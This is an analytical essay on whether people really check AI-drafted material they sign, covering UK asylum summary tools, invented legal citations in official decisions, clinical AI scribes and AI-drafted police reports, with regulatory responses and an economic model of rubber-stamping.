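In a crossover experiment, each participant works on the same cases with and without AI, which shows how AI changes the group's results. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, with nine radiologists and 20 brain scans, half of which included at least one false alarm from the AI. If a radiologist calls a scan clear when working alone but accepts a false alarm weeks later, the AI probably influenced the second answer. The design can't show whether the radiologist studied the scan and found the AI persuasive or simply copied its answer, which matters because only a radiologist who studied the scan could defend the diagnosis afterwards.

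Experiments with planted errors provide better evidence of attention, at least when people catch the errors. A participant who notices that a figure comes from the wrong year must have looked at the table. Missing an error is more ambiguous, because the participant may have tried hard but misunderstood the rules. Accepting correct advice is almost no evidence of attention, because the official who signed 200 correct refusals a day would get a perfect score in an experiment with no errors.

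Researchers can measure how far a recommendation shifts people's choices even when there is no right answer. Wilson and colleagues found a large shift, which suggests that the AI exercised much of the authority over the shortlists, even though participants formally held it. But the shift is an average, so it does not show whether a particular participant would have chosen differently without the AI.

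Some studies, including *What is Human in Judgment?* and *Barriers to AI Adoption*, record participants' answers before and after they see the AI's advice. This comes closest to what an auditor would want, because the first answer shows that the participant had formed their own view. But participants formed that view because the researchers asked them to. An office that shows its staff the recommendation straight away has no such record, and the experiments do not show whether its staff form a view anyway.

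Field studies involve real consequences but usually lack a reliable record of the right answer. When a judge detains a defendant, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have committed another crime if released. The legal paper *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) identifies a similar difficulty in determining whether automation bias affected a decision, since this requires knowing the correct outcome. This is less of an obstacle for accountability, because an investigator can ask which documents an official opened and what their reasons were without knowing whether the decision was right.

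Laboratory participants also rarely have to answer to anyone for their choices. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), the 48 people who made parole decisions were not experts and did not face real prisoners. An official who expects questions from a tribunal might check the tool's recommendations more carefully, or might follow them because doing so offers a ready-made defence.

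Researchers could measure independent judgement more directly by logging which documents reviewers open and asking them to explain a decision without looking at the AI's output. The Joint Research Centre did something similar when it asked professionals to think aloud while they repeated part of the experiment, but only 13 of its 1,411 participants joined that follow-up.

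## How do unread AI outputs enter case files and official decisions?

In most experiments on human review, people know which suggestions come from an AI system, so they can decide how far to trust them. An official who opens a case file may not be told which parts an AI system wrote. The acting chair of the US humanities agency, for example, was not told that ChatGPT's rationales came from an AI system. An unchecked AI-written paragraph can look just like one that a colleague wrote after studying the evidence.

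### How a guess becomes a fact

Suppose an asylum claimant tells an interviewer that the men who attacked her were probably police, because they wore uniforms, although it was dark. An AI tool condenses the 50-page transcript into a one-page summary that includes the sentence "Police officers attacked her." A caseworker pastes the summary into the case file. A colleague who takes over the claim copies the sentence into a draft decision, and somebody else signs the refusal letter. At the appeal, the claimant says that she never saw her attackers clearly. The official defending the refusal relies on the file and suggests that she has changed her story.

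Nobody here did anything unusual. The tool dropped the word "probably" when it wrote the summary, because a summary has to leave words out and qualifications look dispensable. Any warning about possible errors stayed on the tool's screen when the caseworker copied the text, so the file no longer showed that a machine had written it. A provenance record would have kept that information. The signature then gave later readers a reason to think that somebody had checked the sentence, and they had other files to read.

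Clinical notes and police incident reports can follow the same path, except that the person who signs them was usually present at the events.

### The Home Office's two asylum tools

The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, uses two AI tools when it decides asylum claims. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview. Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions about claimants' home countries by finding and summarising the department's country reports. Both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. All asylum decision-makers have had the search tool since July 2025, and the summarisation tool went live on 27 April 2026.

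The department describes the tools as aids. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, told Parliament that caseworkers cannot use the summarisation tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence and case notes first (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Routine quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered every document submitted to support the claim.

If caseworkers follow that rule, a poor summary should do little damage. But the rule is hard to reconcile with the tool's main benefit, which is saving time. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with summaries in the pilot reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a 32 per cent saving that implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Sam Illingworth (2026)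 points out that the minutes saved were minutes of reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead.

Caseworkers may have read whole files faster because the summary gave them the outline first, and they said it refreshed their memory of a case. But the evaluation relied on caseworkers' own records of their work and did not establish whether they read every page, so they may have skipped some.

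### The pilot tested a safer system

During the pilot, technical specialists reviewed every summary before any caseworker used it. They removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The department then reviewed a sample of decisions and found no sign that the tool had made them better or worse. This is reassuring about summaries that have passed an expert check, but it is weak evidence about what happens when caseworkers receive the faulty ones too.

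Even after this screening, six of the 26 users who answered a survey (23 per cent) were not fully confident in the summaries. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed thought a summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because the clinicians interviewed after the knee-scan experiment were just as sure that AI had not misled them.

The summaries also did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left out references to make the pilot technically simpler, and the evaluation suggested that they could reconsider this. A caseworker who doubts one sentence may therefore have to search 50 pages or more. Some caseworkers said that they saved little time without references, presumably because they looked for the passages themselves. If so, caseworkers saved more time when they checked the summaries less.

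### Three checks in a thousand

Since the rollout, specialists have checked only a small sample of summaries. Much of the evidence about this comes from Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. With the help of two MPs, it spent six months gathering ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and replies to freedom of information requests. The group found that specialists had checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated from April to July 2026. It has a reason to prefer alarming figures, but the department supplied the number of checks used to calculate this one.

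The percentage is an estimate, because the experts checked 203 summaries but the department has not disclosed how many the tool produced. Illingworth explains that the Home Office handles an average of 17,515 cases a month, or roughly 70,000 in four months. The tool went live only at the end of April, so three months may be a fairer basis, which would make the share checked about 0.4 per cent. Some cases may also not have produced a summary. But even if the tool had written only 10,000 summaries, the experts would have left about 98 per cent of them unchecked.

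At the pilot's 9 per cent defect rate, about 90 summaries in every 1,000 are defective, and the pilot's screening would have removed all of them. Specialists check three of the 1,000, so on average they come across 0.27 defective ones (3 × 0.09). About three times out of four, they will find nothing wrong.

A sample of 203 is large enough to estimate how often the tool fails, provided the department chose it at random. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22 per cent of the summaries failed the initial assessment. Specialists then examined 56 summaries at a second stage and failed 30, or about 15 per cent of the original 203. Allowing for chance, that result would suggest a true failure rate of roughly 10 to 20 per cent. At 15 per cent, 150 summaries in every 1,000 would be defective, and the three checks would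 find fewer than one on average.

Open Rights Group concludes that the tool makes more errors in live use than it did in the pilot, but the two tests used different standards, which weakens the comparison. In the live checks, a summary fails if specialists judge that it does not help a reader get to know the case, or if it scores badly for consistency. Specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but Illingworth reports that a bad score for this cannot fail a summary by itself. The pilot removed summaries with missing information. The live test was therefore more lenient about omissions, yet its failure rate was higher. However, some summaries may have failed because they were unhelpful, not because they were wrong.

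Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. They can only report errors they notice, and someone who has not studied the transcript is unlikely to notice that a fact is missing.

The department also relies on its ordinary checks of asylum decisions, which do not cover the summary itself and have a poor record. The chief inspector found that the main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for more than two years, Electronic Immigration Network reported. The National Audit Office found "significant or fail errors" in 42 per cent of sampled decisions from the year to May 2025, according to *Regular procedure*, an overview of the UK asylum system. Those errors predate the full rollout of both tools, so caseworkers clearly needed help. But people and checks that missed so many errors will probably miss many of the tool's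 errors too.

### Country reports at second hand

The search tool adds another layer of summary. It draws mainly on Country Policy and Information Notes, which a Home Office team writes chiefly for staff who make or defend asylum decisions (Home Office, *Purpose, methodology and use (accessible)*, 2026). The team condenses other people's reports into a note, the tool condenses the note, and a caseworker may then put one sentence of the result into a refusal letter. A qualification such as "in some regions" could be lost at any of these steps before the letter reaches the claimant.

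In the pilot, caseworkers still had to open the full note, and 79 per cent of those surveyed were confident the tool had represented it accurately. But Open Rights Group found no quality control on the text the search tool generates. A minister confirmed in August 2026 that the department had stopped testing it.

An appeal in July 2026 concerned a Moroccan woman who had fled with her child after what she said was a forced child marriage, rape and years of abuse. The department's refusal letter relied on a country policy and information note (CPIN) dated July 2021, which supposedly showed that Morocco offered enough protection to women in her situation. The Upper Tribunal judge could not find the note, and the team that writes such notes could not confirm that it existed. According to the Law Platform, he concluded that "it appears that no such CPIN has ever existed" and thought the references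 looked AI-generated.

Nobody has established that the Home Office used AI in this letter, let alone that it used the search tool, and the appeal was still in progress. The department eventually produced an unpublished internal note. In it, the department acknowledged that child marriage was widespread and did not call the country safe in general for women fleeing violent husbands or forced marriages. Whatever the origin of the false citation, the letter was more confident than the real note justified. Any official who handled the refusal could have looked up the cited note, but nobody discovered that it was missing until a judge did.

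### Invented rulings in Tasmania, Gujarat and Bombay

In three other decisions that fell apart in 2026, officials relied on court rulings that did not exist.

In December 2024, the Parole Board of Tasmania, an Australian state, barred Susan Neill-Fraser from claiming in the media that she was innocent of murdering her partner. She had been on parole since 2022, after 13 years in prison. In May 2025, the board extended the ban to social media and statements made through other people. The ban was meant to spare the victim's family further distress. If she had broken it, she could have gone back to prison for the seven years left of her sentence, according to SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026).

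The board's secretary prepared a document that cited earlier cases to justify the restriction, and the board imposed it in its own name. The state later accepted that the cases were probably AI hallucinations. The secretary or any board member could have tried to look them up. Novaknown's *Court Invalidates Susan Neill-Fraser's Parole Speech Ban Backed by Nonexistent Cases* (2026) cautions that the reporting does not show that the members generated the citations or relied on them alone. The board averaged 23 matters per meeting in 2024–25, up from 20 a year earlier, but nobody has shown that the heavier workload explains the mistake.

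On 15 September 2026 the Supreme Court of Tasmania declared the restrictions invalid, and the state did not contest this. The judge's grounds were a lack of procedural fairness, legal unreasonableness and uncertainty. News coverage such as The Queenslander's *Murderer’s ‘gag order’ lifted after AI error discovered* (2026) emphasised the false citations, but genuine precedents would not have fixed the uncertainty or the unfair procedure.

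The Point reported in *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser* that the state's attorney-general asked Tasmania's Parole Board to explain itself. Carolino (2026) reported in *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance* that the review will cover any unreliable AI-generated material in the board's cases. The Justice Department is separately examining whether AI informed other parole decisions.

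In the Indian state of Gujarat, the official who used the AI tool also issued the decision. A state tax officer made an order against a firm called Faiz Enterprise, citing rulings that did not exist or were unrelated to the dispute. He admitted to the Gujarat High Court that he had used AI to draft the order, apologised, and explained that he was an inexperienced probationary officer. Thyagarajan, in *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders*, reported the judges' provisional view that the officer had relied "exclusively on the AI generated case laws".

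The officer could have looked up the rulings before he issued the order, and his supervisors had good reason to check his work because he was a probationer. The High Court quashed the order and the related appeal proceedings, according to LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026), so the tax authorities' own appeal process had apparently not corrected the error. Two days before the judgment, a senior tax official issued statewide instructions that AI may only assist decision-makers. The court warned that breaching those instructions would be contempt of court.

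The Bombay case involved a more senior official, a customs commissioner. In August 2026 he or she issued an order against the company Quanta Logistics that cited two Supreme Court judgments. The company's lawyer showed that neither existed in any database. The company had asked the customs department for copies, but the department failed to provide them. The request gave the department a good chance to find the problem itself, but it agreed to give up the order only when the case was before the High Court.

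Joshi's *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments* reports that the judges set the order aside by consent and sent the matter back for a fresh decision. Quanta had argued that the commissioner used AI without applying an independent mind. Because the department consented, the court apparently did not have to rule on that claim, and the commissioner may still reach the same result using genuine authorities.

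### A correct summary that nobody checked

A sceptical lawyer can look up a cited ruling and find that it was invented, but a summary that omits part of a claimant's story gives the lawyer nothing to look up, and every sentence in it may be accurate.

An asylum claimant might spend most of her interview on her political activities and mention once, on page 38 of the transcript, that her brothers have threatened to kill her for leaving her husband. The AI summary describes her politics correctly but omits the threat. The caseworker reads the summary and decides that the political danger is slight. That may well be right, but nobody has considered the threat from her brothers, which could be a separate reason to protect her. The tool has to leave out almost everything to reduce 50 pages to one, and choosing what to keep involves a judgement about relevance that English public law expects the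 decision-maker to make.

A better summary might have included the threat and led to the same decision as a full reading. Even then, the department could show that nothing important was missing only if someone compared the summary with the transcript, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

In the campaign group Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), lawyers who examined the two tools considered it important that both create new text for the decision-maker instead of only indexing or organising existing material, as Electronic Immigration Network reported. Johari (2026) adds that the summary reconstructs the claimant's account without showing where it differs from the original. A search tool that highlighted passages in the transcript could still miss the brothers' threat, but the caseworker would at least be reading the claimant's own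 words in context.

Junior officials who summarise files for their superiors do not usually show the summary to the person concerned either, but they have read the file and can explain later why they left something out. The nearest equivalent for the Home Office's tool is the instructions written for the model, and the department has refused to disclose them. According to Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*, a company called Methods Analytics also worked on the tools, so whoever wrote the instructions may not be an official. If the instructions give too little weight to family threats, the same omission could appear in thousands of files.

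The tool can also help caseworkers notice details they might otherwise miss, since someone on their third transcript of the day may skim past page 38. In the pilot, 77 per cent of the caseworkers surveyed felt that the summary helped them understand a case quickly. There is little risk when a caseworker has read the transcript and uses the summary as a reminder. The risk is much greater when a colleague takes over the file and knows the claimant's story only from the summary.

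The claimant is the person most likely to spot what is missing. Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but Illingworth notes that they never see the summary. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, wrote in August 2026 that claimants are "not specifically told AI has been used". In a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, lawyers argued that the system may breach UK data protection law if claimants cannot correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data. Even a right to correct the summary would be of little use to claimants who do not know the summary exists.

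The British courts service, prosecution service and schools inspectorate have all listed their summarising tools in the government's public register of algorithms. The Home Office has not, and says it is completing such records retrospectively. An entry would make the tool's existence public, but a claimant still couldn't tell whether her own summary had left out, for example, a threat from her brothers.

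## What happens when clinicians and police sign text that AI drafted?

Signatures from doctors and police officers carry weight because the signers have usually met the people in their records. A doctor who signs a clinic note attests to what the patient said, what the examination found and what the doctor concluded. Officers who sign an incident report attest to what they saw and heard. If AI drafted the text and the signer didn't check it against their memory, the record still looks like a first-hand account.

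Other people then act on these records. A hospital doctor may change a patient's medicine because of one line in an earlier note, and an insurer may pay or refuse a bill based on the note. Prosecutors use police reports when deciding whether to charge someone, and judges use them when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*, a summary of work by the law professor Andrew Ferguson, adds that the report is often the only official account of an incident and influences plea bargains. If the case reaches trial, the defence can cross-examine the officer about the report, which is most useful when the report reflects what the officer remembered.

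### From consultation to clinical note

An *ambient scribe* is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It transcribes the speech and labels who said what. A language model then selects what seems medically relevant, condenses it and arranges it under headings such as history, examination, assessment and plan. The doctor is supposed to check the draft against their memory of the visit, correct it, add anything that nobody said aloud, and sign it.

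Mistakes can enter at each step. According to *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, an AI scribe may get the words right but attribute them to the wrong person, recording a doctor's question as something the patient reported, or a father's illness as the patient's own. When the model writes the note, it may reverse a denial, for example by recording chest pain when the patient said they had none. Doctors can easily miss these errors because the sentences read naturally.

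Other errors are too strange to mislead anyone. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-speaking clinic where the scribe turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). The same clinic found a more dangerous error. After a patient talked about their cancer treatment, the draft written for the cardiologist included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". If the cardiologist had signed it, a later reader could have taken the line for the cardiologist's own recommendation.

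AI scribes also record guesses as facts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of a bill on police reports, includes a doctor's account to California legislators of a scribe that described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user because the patient had mentioned pine needles in their yard. A label like that could affect how staff treat the patient for years. *Beyond human ears* reports that scribes have documented examinations that never took place. A doctor who signs such a note is vouching for an examination that only the doctor could have done, and an insurer may pay for it.

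### What doctors catch before they sign

*Beyond human ears* reports hallucination rates of around 1 to 3 per cent, but some researchers count only invented facts, while others also count omissions. If 2 per cent of notes contained an invented fact, a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would need to catch about two such notes in a five-day week.

Omissions seem harder to avoid. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care. All six left out words or information at least once, although the evaluators rated every product's notes as good or excellent overall.

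*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of them for omissions, hallucinations, bias and material that did not belong. They also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. The physicians were well placed to judge, because an outsider with only the note cannot tell what the patient said. But they could report only the errors they noticed, and they did not rate the other 95 per cent of the notes.

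There is some good evidence that doctors revise AI drafts before signing them. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edited most AI-assisted notes before signing, and made the heaviest changes to the assessment and plan, where their reasoning matters most. Those who faced closer scrutiny over billing or legal claims put more effort into corrections. Some used the AI scribe only for the sections they trusted it to write.

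However, edits to the treatment plan do not show that anyone checked the patient's history. A doctor might carefully rewrite the treatment advice and miss that the draft attributes the father's stroke to the patient. Like a low override rate, an unedited note could mean either that the AI made no errors or that nobody caught them.

### Less typing, but how much less?

*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that, in one simulation of primary care, documentation took up 36.3 per cent of a consultation without an AI scribe and 11.2 per cent with one. Consultations with a scribe were also shorter on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

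Time savings look smaller in real clinics. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* describes a randomised trial in which doctors spent about 9.5 per cent less time on notes but had to correct clinically significant errors in the drafts. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* combined the available studies, and its estimate of time saved was too uncertain to rule out that AI scribes added time.

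The evidence that scribes make the work less tiring is stronger. In a randomised trial included in the same meta-analysis, with 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties, both scribes tested reduced the physicians' task load. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, burnout among clinicians at six US health systems fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent after 30 days. That study had no comparison group, so other factors may have contributed to the fall.

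Doctors at the cardiology clinic noticed that they made more eye contact once they no longer had to type. This could help with accountability, because a doctor who has listened closely is better able to check the draft. But some doctors work out what they think while writing the note, and a finished draft gives them less reason to think the case through.

### Replies to patients

AI also drafts answers to the messages patients send through hospital websites and apps. Clinicians have good reason to want this help. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that the COVID-19 pandemic drove a 157 per cent increase in these messages and that the volume has stayed high.

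*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, published from 2023 to 2025, of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used. The drafts tended to be longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

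Checking a reply can be harder than checking a note, because the doctor may not have seen the patient for months and so has no fresh memory to compare it with. If the draft tells a patient that a blood result is nothing to worry about, the doctor has to open the file to check. The frequent edits in the pilots are reassuring, but those clinicians were new to the tool and found many of its drafts unhelpful. Clinicians may check less once most drafts are good enough to send.

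### From body camera to police report

Police departments have similar reasons to use AI. *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (Daily Press, 2026) describes short-staffed Michigan departments that hope to save time with Draft One, a tool from Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains how the software drafts a police report. When an officer stops recording, the system uploads the body camera's audio and transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft. The officer selects the recording, enters the type of incident, how serious the charge is and whether there was an arrest, and can type or dictate further details. A language model turns the transcript and these details into a narrative of up to about 800 words, written in the first person by default.

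Draft One uses the audio but not the video, so it misses a raised fist unless somebody mentions it. Where something seems to be missing, it inserts a bracketed prompt for the officer to replace. Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see and decide. This may preserve details they would otherwise forget, but a hasty interpretation ("he's going for something") can then reach the draft as if it were an observation.

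During a police call in Heber City, Utah, a television was showing *The Princess and the Frog*, and the AI-drafted report said the officer had turned into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) retells the story and points out that nobody would approve such a report. It contrasts this error with a draft that says a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he had only reached "toward" it. A tired officer could easily miss that change, and it could justify a search or a shooting.

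Before submitting the report, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it in detail, believe it accurately represents "my recollection" and are willing to testify to its accuracy. This is Axon's standard wording, which departments can change. Officers who work in Axon's evidence system can copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before the software asks them to sign anything.

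Police departments can switch on two safeguards against officers signing drafts they haven't read. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim that a spy network consisted of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer deletes them. The other requires the officer to change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words. Neither shows that the officer compared the draft with what happened, because an officer can delete the absurd sentences without checking the rest, and moving words around counts towards the required changes.

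Another setting lets officers generate drafts from any recording they have permission to use, including other people's. An officer could then sign for "my recollection" of events that a colleague's camera recorded. According to the guide, people in new user roles can read transcripts and use Draft One but cannot play the video unless an administrator allows it. If a department overlooked this, officers in those roles would have to check drafts without the footage.

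### Speed and quality of police drafts

Axon claims that Draft One halves the time officers spend on reports. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July 2025 that the only randomised trial of this claim had found no measurable difference. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, decided not to keep the tool after a three-month trial, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025).

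The criminologist Ian Adams, who led the randomised trial, later studied the quality of police reports with several colleagues. According to SmarterArticles, 92 police supervisors rated 80 reports without knowing that officers had used Draft One for 20 of them. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. When asked which reports involved AI, they did no better than chance.

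Twenty reports is a small sample, and a supervisor's rating does not show whether a report matches the footage. Still, the study suggests that supervisors cannot give AI-assisted reports extra attention unless something on the page identifies them.

### Should police keep the first draft?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, investigated Draft One in 2025. It found that the system did not save the original draft. Once an officer had pasted the text into the report and closed the window, nobody could tell which sentences the AI had written.

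Axon chose this design to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors, one of its product managers said at a public discussion. If a draft exists, the defence may ask for it. Another employee added that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version. In a statement quoted in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, the company also argued that police have long kept only the final report, not the changes officers and supervisors made along the way. It pointed out that a permanent log shows each use of Draft One.

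EFF argues that a word processor draft contains one person's thinking, whereas a Draft One report combines the officer's words with the output of a company's software. Axon is right that a traditional report may also contain a supervisor's wording, but the supervisor and the officer can both testify about what they wrote. EFF has the better argument, because a court has good reason to want to know whether the AI introduced the claim that a suspect threatened someone, even if an officer's earlier version of their own sentence may reveal little.

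Without the AI's draft, only the officer's recollection can distinguish the officer's words from the software's. Officers could therefore blame the software for their own lies, and they would have no proof when an error really did come from it. The log shows who used the tool and on which recording, but not the text it generated.

Some departments could not find their AI-assisted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, which puts a disclosure on each AI-assisted report, found more than 3,000 with a keyword search.

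Axon has since changed its position in response to new laws. It announced an option, due for release in December 2025, that lets US departments keep the original draft. The option is off by default and does not save versions between the original draft and the final report.

Even a department that turns it on will have an incomplete record of where the text came from, because the system does not store the details that officers type or dictate before the AI writes the draft. Suppose the saved draft says that the driver smelled of alcohol, but nobody mentions alcohol on the recording. The officer may have supplied that detail, or the model may have invented it. The log would show that the officer added some details, but not what they were.

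### What the officer remembers

Officers who receive a draft only have to recognise what happened, rather than recall it as they would when writing the report themselves. A fluent account can shape what they think they remember, much as an early recommendation can anchor someone who reviews a case. Months later, an officer may reread the report before giving evidence. If a defence lawyer then asks about the suspect's hand, the officer may sincerely answer from memory of the report rather than of the event.

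The trials of Draft One measured writing time and quality, so they do not show how often this happens. A saved first draft would help the defence ask about this, but could not restore the officer's original memory. A short account given before the officer saw the draft would be better evidence. Draft One invites officers to dictate almost exactly this kind of account, but does not keep it.

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided not to accept any police narratives produced with AI assistance, but left open the possibility of accepting them once the technology improves.

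A federal judge has also questioned use-of-force reports by immigration agents. Body-camera footage showed an agent asking ChatGPT for help with a report. *ICE agents using AI 'may explain the inaccuracy of these reports'* (Lauer, 2025) reported that the agent had given it a brief description and some images. In a two-sentence footnote to a November 2025 opinion, Judge Sara Ellis wrote that any use of ChatGPT for such reports further undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why the reports did not match the footage, according to the passage quoted by Above the Law.

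The footnote is about how credible the reports are and does not bar agents from using AI. But the agent's method was worse in one important respect than using Draft One, which at least starts from a transcript of the incident. ChatGPT had only a few facts and pictures. A force report has to explain what the agent perceived and why force seemed necessary at that moment. A language model can write a typical justification from a short description, but it has no access to the agent's actual reasons.

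### California and Utah

In October 2025 California became the second state, after Utah, to require police to disclose when AI helped write a report, according to Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate emerging practice*. California's public defenders sponsored the bill, SB 524, while associations of police chiefs and officers opposed it. Kate Chatfield, who leads the public defenders' association, argued in a California Senate press release that police narratives too often become "the default truth".

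The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025), has four main requirements for AI-assisted reports:

- The report must name every AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote it fully or in part.
- The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct".
- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.
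- For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any footage it worked from.

Only the signed report counts as the officer's statement. This protects officers who correct the AI's mistakes, since the defence cannot treat the draft as their earlier statement. But the defence can still compare the draft with the signed report. EFF supported the law because it would let judges, defence lawyers and auditors see which parts an officer had written.

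The law covers tools that draft narratives from camera recordings or from an officer's dictated report, so it might not cover a local officer who typed a few lines into ChatGPT and attached photographs. It does not cover federal immigration agents, because it applies only to state and local agencies. It also does not specify what happens if an agency loses the first draft, so a judge would have to decide whether the loss affects the evidence.

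Utah's rule has applied since May 2025 and covers more tools, but it requires agencies to keep fewer records. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a disclaimer on any police report or other law enforcement record created partly with generative AI, which would include a report written with ChatGPT. The author must also certify that they have read the record and reviewed it for accuracy. The agency does not have to keep the AI draft, so a defence lawyer in Utah may know that AI helped to write a report without being able to find out which parts.

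Neither state requires officers to distinguish what they remember from what they accepted in the draft because it seemed right. An officer with no memory of the incident could check the draft against the transcript and honestly sign either certification.

A follow-up bill, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have made agencies publish their AI policies and safeguard settings, including whether they insert obvious errors or require a minimum amount of editing. The state Senate approved it 28–0 in February 2026. The bill tracker FastDemocracy (2026) lists no House approval, and the House returned the bill in March. In Wyoming, where police in three cities have been testing AI for reports and evidence, no state law specifically requires disclosure or the preservation of drafts, according to SmarterArticles.

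### Fuller notes and first-hand accounts

People have always left things out of these records. A doctor who writes the day's notes in the evening will forget some of what patients said, and an officer at the end of a twelve-hour shift may write three lines about a complicated argument. *For the record* reports that AI-drafted clinical notes score well for organisation and thoroughness, and that reviewers often prefer them. It also reports that they can contain errors serious enough to change a patient's treatment. A fuller note helps the next doctor only if its extra details are true, and it gives the signatory more text to check.

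The case for AI drafts is stronger in medicine than in policing. Doctors who read a note later mainly need to know what is wrong with the patient and what treatment they have had. A draft that the treating doctor has checked properly can give them this information as well as a note typed from memory, and the patient can often correct mistakes at the next visit. A police report is also evidence of what one witness, the officer, perceived, and the person it describes may be in custody and have good reason to dispute it. The recording can settle what people said, but not what the officer saw outside the frame or why the officer was afraid.

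The loss also depends on the incident. For a stolen bicycle with no suspect, the report may only ever support an insurance claim, so it matters little whether the officer chose the words. Axon makes a similar distinction in its default settings, which block Draft One for felonies and for any incident that led to an arrest, though departments can remove both blocks.

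## Who really decides when the signatory lacks time, information or power?

A doctor who signs an AI-drafted clinic note was usually at the appointment and can correct the draft. Many signatories are less able to catch or correct mistakes. They may have only seconds for each case, know nothing about it beyond what the tool shows them, or work for an employer that penalises disagreement with the tool. They still have formal authority, but in practice the decision is made by whoever produced the recommendation or set the conditions for accepting it.

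### A model of rubber-stamping

Companies had this problem before they had AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss who has the right to choose a project and an adviser who can only suggest one. The paper uses "real authority" to mean the authority someone actually exercises. Both people can investigate the options. The boss learns the payoffs of every project with probability E, and the adviser with probability e. Otherwise, each learns nothing.

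An informed boss picks the project that suits the boss best, whatever the adviser proposed. If only the adviser is informed, the boss approves the proposal, so the adviser has decided the outcome. This happens with probability (1 − E) × e, where E is the probability that the boss is informed and e is the probability that the adviser is. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

Suppose the boss is an official and the adviser is an AI tool that finds an answer in 90 per cent of cases, so e = 0.9. The official might have time to study one case in ten (E = 0.1) or half of them (E = 0.5):

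| | E = 0.1 | E = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Official settles the outcome | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Tool settles the outcome | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Neither has an answer | 0.09 | 0.05 |

To bring the tool's share below 10 per cent, the official would have to study about 89 per cent of the cases.

The override rate would not reveal these shares. An official who studies half the cases, and disagrees with the tool in a tenth of those, decides half the outcomes but overrides only 5 per cent of its recommendations. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates, but warn that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect to be rejected.

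The boss in the model has a good reason to approve proposals unread. Choosing a project without information is dangerous because at least one would be disastrous, whereas the adviser's favourite is never worse for the boss than doing nothing. If a proposal could do serious harm, the boss can refuse to approve anything until the adviser supplies evidence that rules out the harmful option. This works only if the boss can check the evidence easily. For example, an official can check a summary that cites the interview transcript, but a bare risk score comes with no evidence to check.

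The model leaves out the people affected by the decision. Approving unread proposals may be the best policy for a busy boss, but when that boss is a public official, a claimant may have a legal right to the official's own judgement.

### Better tools, less attention

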